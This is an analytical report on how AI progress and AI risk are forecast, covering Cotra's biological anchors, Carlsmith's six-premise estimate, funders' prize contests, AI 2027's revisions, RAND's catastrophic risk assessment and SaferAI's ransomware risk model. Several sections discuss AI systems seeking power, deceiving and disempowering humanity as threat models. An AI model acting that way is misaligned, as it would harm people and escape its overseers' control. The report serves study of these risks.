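Rosenberg also acknowledged that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He was underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress, and said the institute was still trying to identify the people worth trusting. He had found surprisingly few experts who expected the enormous changes that leaders of AI companies predict, so his panels could not yet fairly test that view against more gradual ones. He thought probabilities worked best alongside detailed research reports, which often did not exist.

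These admissions make his account more believable, since they weaken the case for his own funding. But outsiders cannot examine his strongest evidence for the institute's influence. Later in the discussion he wrote that, because of confidentiality, the institute had mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge their value. Clients probably would not have cooperated without that confidentiality. Citations are easier to count, but they show that somebody read a forecast, not that it led to a better decision.

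The trader answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That applies to the institute's assessment of itself. The trader's own interest ran against his argument, since, as he acknowledged, he had done well out of forecasting and would gain status if people thought it useful.

With the fund gone, grantmakers who work on AI will increasingly compare forecasting projects with other ways of making AI safer. One commenter welcomed this because forecasting would have to meet the same standard as everything else. The comparison gives forecasters another reason to choose questions about AI. Rosenberg said most of the institute's funding had already gone to AI forecasts or to automating its research.

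## Forecasts made for philanthropic funders and the public: from "biological anchors" to AI 2027

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid other organisations to forecast the future of AI, but its own staff wrote some of the most influential estimates. A foundation that wants to reduce the risks of AI has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. That depends on when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. In 2020 and 2021, two of the foundation's researchers made numerical estimates of both.

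### Biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* noted that the foundation called the report informal, although it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as software that raises the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year.

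She asked when a developer could first afford enough computation to train such software. To answer this, she estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would become cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on one training run.

Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Three of them assumed a neural network about as powerful as a human brain, and differed in how long the network had to work on each task before learning whether it had succeeded.

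| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains over the whole of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

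Epoch AI explains that the remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six figures were far too low. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

The largest requirement is ten trillion times the smallest, so the date depended heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the draft might contain errors and did not yet represent the foundation's institutional view. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, called the method the best available for making a best guess. In a follow-up for sceptics, he argued that the anchors set bounds on the date but did not pinpoint it.

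Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He has acknowledged that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and says he uses models partly to refine his own. Cotra's model mostly returned its assumptions, as Bill Keepin had shown IIASA's energy models did. But she had published the assumptions in a form that others could change, so Kokotajlo could say exactly where he disagreed with her.

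In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. She now works at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and in January 2026 she published forecasts for the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by March her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated the probability that AI will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so that he could multiply them.

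| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
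| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His headline estimate was about 5%. That allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If they become feasible, the remaining five premises give 8%, which is the fairer figure to compare with estimates that assume powerful AI.

Multiplying a chain of probabilities like this magnifies small differences of opinion. If a reader raised Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five premises to 75%, 90%, 55%, 75% and 55%, no single change would exceed 15 points, but the product would rise to 14.5%, nearly three times his result. Carlsmith's reviewers used the same framework and reached estimates about six orders of magnitude apart, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023). Carlsmith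 raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, calls Carlsmith's method a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argues that anyone who divides an event into enough steps and cautiously gives each a middling probability will end up with a low overall probability. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they tend to set the later probabilities too low. The criticism doesn't show which of the six probabilities is wrong, though, and readers who distrust the result can at least examine each one.

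### Did the estimates steer the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that these two reports had controlled the foundation's funding and promoted bad estimates at the expense of better ones, and he asked insiders to prove him wrong. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the foundation's view, and that his own institute should address their premises if it wanted funding.

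One person who tried had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Yudkowsky had grouped with the foundation. Eight people's median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, a defender of the foundation wrote that most of its AI safety money had probably gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than the reports' headline figures. Many staff thought they could do more good if AI came soon, so they prepared for that case.

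This is a sensible way to use a forecast. If a grant would achieve a lot should AI arrive by 2031 but little should it arrive in 2052, the decision depends on the 10% chance by 2031, and the median could be wrong by decades without changing it. But applicants saw the published median and had reason to write proposals that fitted it. They also had few other funders to turn to. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the foundation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Open Philanthropy also admits there that it was slow to act on the view that better AI made technical safety research more valuable.

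Both sides relied heavily on memory. The evidence is probably enough to reject the claim that dissenting forecasts had no influence on grants, but it does not show how many applicants adjusted their proposals towards a date they did not believe.

One forecast in Cotra's chain also held up well. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that she had expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, whereas the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated training costs.

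### Paying people to change a number

The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, announced prizes for published analysis that moved his own probabilities past certain thresholds. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Beckstead's question | His estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
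|---|---|---|---|
| Will loss of control of AI wreck humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Beckstead explained that the figures were fair betting odds, blended from several intuitive models. He was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis but thought his total somewhat low, and he cited Cotra's report on how much computation AGI would need. Two Open Philanthropy reports therefore helped set the numbers that a second funder was paying people to challenge. Beckstead wrote that a better answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

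The upper threshold was harder to reach than the lower one. Moving a judge from 15% to above 75% means multiplying the odds by more than 17, while moving the judge below 3% means dividing them by only about 6. Even a fair judge would have paid out more often to sceptics. A judge with consistent beliefs can't expect to change them in a known direction, so the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the one she holds now. If Beckstead had been sure to end up at either 7% or 35%, he should have given 7% a probability of 5/7, because 5/7 × 7% + 2/7 × 35% = 15%.

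The rules included a safeguard against a judge who refused to change their mind. Good Judgment Inc would choose a panel of superforecasters to read a selection of the entries, and the fund would pay at least $200,000 if the panel thought it had wrongly denied one of the large prizes. People who agreed with Beckstead could compete for a separate $200,000 prize for the best reference work on a question. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the safeguard could be used. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment was now very unlikely. Somebody who had been drafting an entry wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* that the $1.5 million had always seemed out of reach and that the smaller prizes were the realistic incentive.

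Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest on similar questions, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. It kept the judges anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of their probability estimates, which was 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts.

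*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists the six winners the judges chose from 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing from interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A second-prize essay put the chance of deceptive AI at under 1% by default, and a third-prize essay argued that AI trained by imitation is probably safe. When a reader asked how far the essays had changed the foundation's views, Schukraft replied in the comments that the entries had not moved the judges "a ton". He added that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview, so it was no surprise that sceptical essays won.

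Yudkowsky saw this as a bureaucracy pretending to be daring. He said that anyone could have predicted that the money would go to critics who wanted the foundation to worry less, while events gave it more reason to worry. The charge is partly fair, because the winners leaned toward less worry even though an essay arguing for 50% could have challenged a judge at 5% as much as the reverse. The contest did not reward agreement, and Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes liked an essay for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. But it also didn't deliver the changed beliefs that its scoring formula was mostly meant to reward. Readers never learned which arguments had moved which judge, or by how much.

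One losing entry shows how numbers circulate among people who share a funder. The entry took 17% from Metaculus as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and divided it by Cotra's 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which gave 26%. From this it derived an existential risk of 11.7%, and it noted that this compared well with Metaculus's 12%. But the 12% came from multiplying the same 17% by another Metaculus estimate, so the two results agreed partly because they shared an input.

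### AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded prediction of the early 2020s in 2021 and later worked at OpenAI, which he left in 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a charity that is funded entirely by donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. It publishes its forecasts and policy proposals for the public, and nobody commissions the forecasts for a particular decision. In September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

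Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years, on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding at the leading company, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They wrote two endings, one with a slowdown and one with a race, and said that their goal was predictive accuracy.

Few readers noticed that the authors did not expect this to happen by 2027. Scott Alexander, one of them, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and that the other authors' medians were even later. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A note added to the website in November 2025 also says that 2027 was the most likely year.

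A forecast's most likely year can be much earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of superhuman AI before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread over many later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 is only 25%.

### A model that hardly noticed its starting point

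AI 2027 came with a model of when AI would match the best human coders. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can usually complete. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model gave early dates across a very wide range of inputs because of how it treated accelerating progress.

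The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares a starting horizon of one hour with one about 1,000 times shorter, assuming that the first doubling takes five months and that AI can replace coders once its horizon reaches about 1,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
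|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 months | 33 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 100 months | 44 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that can barely do anything is only 11 months behind one that can work for an hour. The first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, wherever it starts. The forecast therefore follows largely from the assumed acceleration.

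Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, conceded some errors and corrected them. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do any coding task a person can do would have no finite horizon. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards somewhere, but it doesn't show where or how sharply. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that disagreement about acceleration could lead to vastly different predictions.

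Their new favourite method starts from the factor by which AI already speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from this factor and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the factor reaches 20, when AI can replace human coders. Kokotajlo's inputs, a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, give a date of May 2028.

This version's forecast does change with its inputs. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up was 1.04, from a METR study, and starting from that figure moves the date to spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4, which moves it to September 2027. The group thought the employees were probably biased upwards and METR's figure downwards. It also published a web application in which anybody can change the three numbers, so outsiders can check in a minute how the forecast depends on them, whereas a similar check took Keepin months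 at IIASA.

### Later, then sooner

Since publishing the scenario, the group has moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a rebuilt model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update give these medians for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

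| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's assessment of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. The 65% came from averaging over categories, which they thought was the better indicator. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts thought even 65% was generous, since the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the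 scenario had implied and much of the grade came from benchmark scores and data centres. One of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

On 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR reported that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that unless developers deliberately slowed down, 2027 would probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

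The new forecast follows from METR's figures by a short calculation. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group reported the miss itself and listed possible reasons for it.

Both inputs are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the forecast, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence for its view that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. If AI accounted for half of the extra speed instead of 80%, its contribution would be about 1.45 times.

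The group tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also kept only the runs of its older model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027. But those runs were among the most extreme the model produced, so this result depends on the part of the model least tested against past data.

### A date in the title

A funder could use Cotra's whole probability distribution, but the public mostly remembers a year, and AI 2027 had one in its title. It also had a plot with named months, which is much easier to retell than a probability curve. When the AI 2027 team published later dates, some journalists treated them as a retreat from a confident prediction. In January 2026 the team had to publish a correction, saying that it had never been sure AGI would arrive in 2027 (Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts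 Have Changed Since AI 2027*).

Yudkowsky wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the title sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. One author replied that he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead, and that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected in time. The vaguer title would probably have attracted less notice. The November 2026 update repeats the pattern. Its title says that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but according to the text, the group rushed the update out, the modelling may contain errors, and the most powerful systems described might well not arrive before 2028.

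The group's record of revisions is mostly to its credit. In 2025, when it had just become famous for an early date, it moved its dates later, and it published the low probability its model had given to what METR found. But it has changed its milestone from AGI to an automated coder and then to a superhuman researcher, which makes the forecasts difficult to compare. The last three revisions also all moved the same way. A forecaster who uses evidence fully should be as likely to revise in one direction as in the other, so the group may have been reacting too slowly. This is weak evidence, though, because three revisions would all move the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

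The group also called for an industry-wide pause in the post announcing the forecast, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. Its members may want a pause because they believe the date, and their move to later dates in 2025 suggests that their wish for a pause did not determine the date. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, the forecast can be tested by the end of 2027. But it assumes that developers do not deliberately slow down, so nobody will be able to test it if the group gets its pause.

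## Estimates for governments: RAND's catastrophic risk assessment and AI risk models

The AI Futures Project chose its own questions, but a government that wants an estimate usually sets the question in a law or a contract. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of dangers to civilisation over the next 30 years. The Act, as quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation.

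The Act also required officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and to test it in an exercise. Officials gave the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department under contract. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024) announced the result.

### A law that left room for no number

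The Act called for estimates of likelihood only where these were reasonably feasible and credible. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used this latitude in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, describing the likelihood of each of the six threats named in the Act in a different form. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the computer scientist who wrote with Kapoor.)

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
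| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Other people's estimates, from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure, but natural pandemics will increase |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

Over the Act's 30 years, the first row gives a chance of about three in a million for the asteroid, and the second gives a 0.2% chance of a supervolcano eruption. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. Risk analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where they don't know, or can't agree on, which model fits the situation, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

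Willis and colleagues expected readers to ask for probabilities but did not build the report around them. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and they thought even expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts) would probably fall short for such a new risk. They also doubted that a single scale could usefully compare threats as different as AI and volcanoes. Instead they asked the same questions about each threat, including how it could unfold, what it would harm and where people could intervene. In 1978, the panel that reviewed the reactor safety study had similarly recommended mapping possible accidents without insisting on a number for everything.

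The client made it easier to decline to give a figure. The Department of Homeland Security had to satisfy a statute, and could do so with a reasoned refusal to give one. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had wanted a probability to show the public.

### Judgements in words

The chapter on AI gives no probability, but it still makes judgements of likelihood. Willis and colleagues wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from humanity in the next 30 years, and that the likelihood over a century was unknowable. They thought AI was about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans were, a likelihood that "seems high as it is". Sherman Kent would have asked them for odds, and many officials would take "no compelling evidence" to mean "unlikely". Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence in an estimate is not the same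 as low probability.

They also reported figures from surveys of machine learning researchers, although they had explained why they would have little confidence in such estimates. The surveys had found a median probability of an extremely bad outcome of 5% in 2016 and 2022, and 2% in 2019. A reader who needs a number will probably remember the 5%.

Deep uncertainty also affected the advice on planning. For nuclear war, the report lists stockpiles of food and medicine and arrangements to keep the government running. For AI, it says that response and recovery are "not applicable" because nobody knows how the catastrophe would happen. That seems too strong, since the same chapter describes AI failures that could cause widespread power cuts, and hospitals would need generators whatever the cause. Because the Act was meant to produce plans for protecting civilians, this gap matters more than the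 missing percentage.

The report recommended, among other things, a larger programme of federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty. That would suit RAND, which sells research to the federal government, but the recommendation also follows from the lack of evidence, so it is only a weak sign of bias.

### Who pays RAND now

The Air Force was once almost RAND's only outside funder, but in fiscal 2022 it supplied 13% of RAND's revenue, according to RAND figures reproduced by InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political organisations. Federal agencies together still supplied $272.9 million of RAND's $356.2 million revenue, or 77%, but none supplied more than 18%. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the catastrophic risk assessment, supplied 15%. Private foundations gave 5%, individual philanthropists 4% and companies 1%. RAND can therefore risk displeasing one department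 more easily than it could in 1950, but displeasing the whole government would still threaten most of its revenue.

RAND's AI work drew criticism over a much smaller source of money, Open Philanthropy. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's October executive order on AI, including the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, which favoured similar policies, had given RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics suspected that the money had shaped RAND's advice. RAND replied that its staff had provided technical expertise at officials' request.

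The $15 million in grants equaled about 4% of RAND's revenue the year before, but four-fifths of what all private foundations had given it that year. The grants could therefore matter a great deal to RAND's AI researchers while hardly affecting the rest of the organization. They are a poor explanation for the views of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council and in the White House science office before he joined in July 2022. He had also once run IARPA, the agency behind the ACE forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy may have funded RAND because it already liked his views. In that case it would have selected RAND for those views rather than pressured it to adopt them, but this could still narrow the range of advice the White House received.

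The 2024 assessment is some evidence against the critics. Willis and colleagues thanked Matheny for his advice, yet they described the idea that a highly capable AI would cause a global catastrophe as a thought exercise "in philosophical AI circles". RAND would be unlikely to have published that a year after the grants if it had adjusted its position on AI to please Open Philanthropy. But a different team wrote the assessment and a different client paid for it, so it is better evidence about RAND's tolerance for disagreement than about the researchers who worked on the executive order.

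RAND has since expanded this work and now has a division for global and emerging risks, with one centre on AI and security and another on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence. RAND introduces the paper by noting that a growing number of experts believe such AI is possible. The paper's title refers to "an Uncertain Future", so RAND is still asking how to plan without a settled probability.

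### What Europe asks of AI companies

The American assessment was a single commission, while European rules create a continuing demand for estimates. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how providers can meet those duties. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code asks companies both to model and to estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods that it does not define. The systemic risks it covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

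The code lets a company express its estimate as a score, a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution. The company may use words and need not give a percentage. A regulator can therefore demand an estimate but has no agreed standard for rejecting a bad one. California's law on frontier AI has a similar gap. It defines the harm in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but largely leaves companies to decide how to assess the risk.

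SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, has tried to fill this gap with calculations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### One ransomware model, step by step

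The team first defined scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. It classified attackers using RAND's scale, which runs from amateur attempts to operations by the most capable states. Of the 560 possible combinations, the team kept nine that it thought realistic, common or likely to change with AI. In one, a criminal group in the middle of the scale breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts the company's data, then demands money.

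The team then estimated the yearly damage without AI, using the number of groups, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss when it does. To get the chance of success, the team divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps, as engineers do along a branch of an event tree. The inputs came from sources such as police forces and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers would catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and gives little evidence about small errors.

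Working out what AI changes was the hard part. The team ranked the tasks in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. It then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate each quantity for criminals using that model. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and then revised them.

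Finally, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplied these values to get one possible yearly loss. It repeated this many times. The average of the results is the expected loss, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

### How the range widens

A small version with invented figures shows how the calculation behaves. It has six quantities, three of which are steps of the attack.

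| Quantity | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 75 to 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 30 to 120 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 25% | 15% to 40% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| Chance of stealing and locking the data | 50% | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 |

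Without AI, 5% of 5,000 attempts succeed, which makes 250 successful attacks and a yearly loss of $50 million. With the best guesses for AI, 9% of 9,000 attempts succeed, which makes 810 successful attacks and a yearly loss of $162 million. The loss more than triples because the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by 80%.

The uncertainty grows in the same way. Each quantity's highest value in the table is at most four times its lowest, but multiplying all the lowest values gives $5.4 million and multiplying all the highest gives $3.7 billion, nearly 700 times as much.

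If the errors in the six inputs were unrelated, all six would be very unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and errors by the same factor in either direction are equally likely. A simulation would then give a 90% range for the yearly loss of roughly $35 million to $560 million. That range spans a factor of 16, which is much less than 700 but still four times the factor spanned by the widest input. Its lower end is below the $50 million loss without AI, so the result would be consistent with AI making no difference.

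Suppose a regulator forbids models that add to a threat whose expected yearly loss exceeds $500 million. The best guess of $162 million and the simulated average of about $200 million are both well below this limit, but the simulation also gives about a 7% chance that the true figure is above it. The model would pass if the rule refers to the average but could fail if it refers to a cautious upper value, and which one the rule should use can't be decided by calculation.

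The range also depends on whether the errors are unrelated. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume they are, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If the six errors always moved together, the range would span the full factor of nearly 700. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, because six quantities have 15 pairs that could be linked and ten have 45. SaferAI's models capture some of the links, because every estimate depends on the AI's test results and each simulated case uses a single expert's figures throughout. If an expert is pessimistic about several steps, those pessimistic figures appear in the same case.

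### Human and simulated experts

The nine experts covered only the ransomware attack on small companies. Extending the exercise would have cost too much, so the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate AI's effect in the other scenarios while answering as five imaginary cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

For the ransomware scenario, the team had answers from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps also multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A company's choice of which group to ask could therefore greatly change the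 estimate a regulator received.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In the models, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to raise the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. This is unsurprising, since the team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers. AI appeared to reduce the loss in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues explain these reductions by saying that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and that the experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

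The second explanation is a flaw in the method. For quantities without an upper limit, the team calculates the mean by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss per attack without AI has a best guess of $100,000 and a range of $50,000 to $1 million. The high end pulls the mean up to about $242,000. A simulated expert then estimates the loss with AI, raising the best guess to $110,000 but giving a range of only $80,000 to $150,000. The mean falls to about $112,000, so the modelled loss per attack drops by more than half even though the expert thought AI made attacks slightly more costly.

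Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions for now. They published the numbers so that experts could find precisely where they disagree. That is a good reason, and publication also made the flaw above easier to find. They also argue that numbers can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't rise, somebody can look for the mistake. This works best for common crimes such as ransomware. Even there, companies hide attacks and criminals don't publish their failures, so both the inputs and the real losses are uncertain.

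### Five traditions and two methods

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They found five research traditions that could contribute to AI risk models, none of which is sufficient alone.

| Tradition | What it offers | Where it falls short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear power and aerospace | Ways to break an accident into parts and combine their probabilities | Assumes that analysts can list the failures in advance |
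| Analysis of catastrophic AI risks | Descriptions of how AI could cause mass harm | Mostly without probabilities |
| Cybersecurity risk quantification | Estimates of how often attacks happen and what they cost | Designed for human attackers whose methods change slowly |
| Bayesian networks | Diagrams of causes, with probabilities that new evidence can update | Need many estimates that experts find hard to give |
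| Thresholds and red lines, from arms control | Limits that nobody may cross | Mostly in words, such as "meaningful uplift" |

The paper compares SaferAI's method with a second one, which several of its authors had developed with colleagues. The second method uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. SaferAI's method follows particular attacks in detail, so it is better at showing which step a defender should block. The network represents the wider system, including defences, and directly estimates the probability of crossing the threshold.

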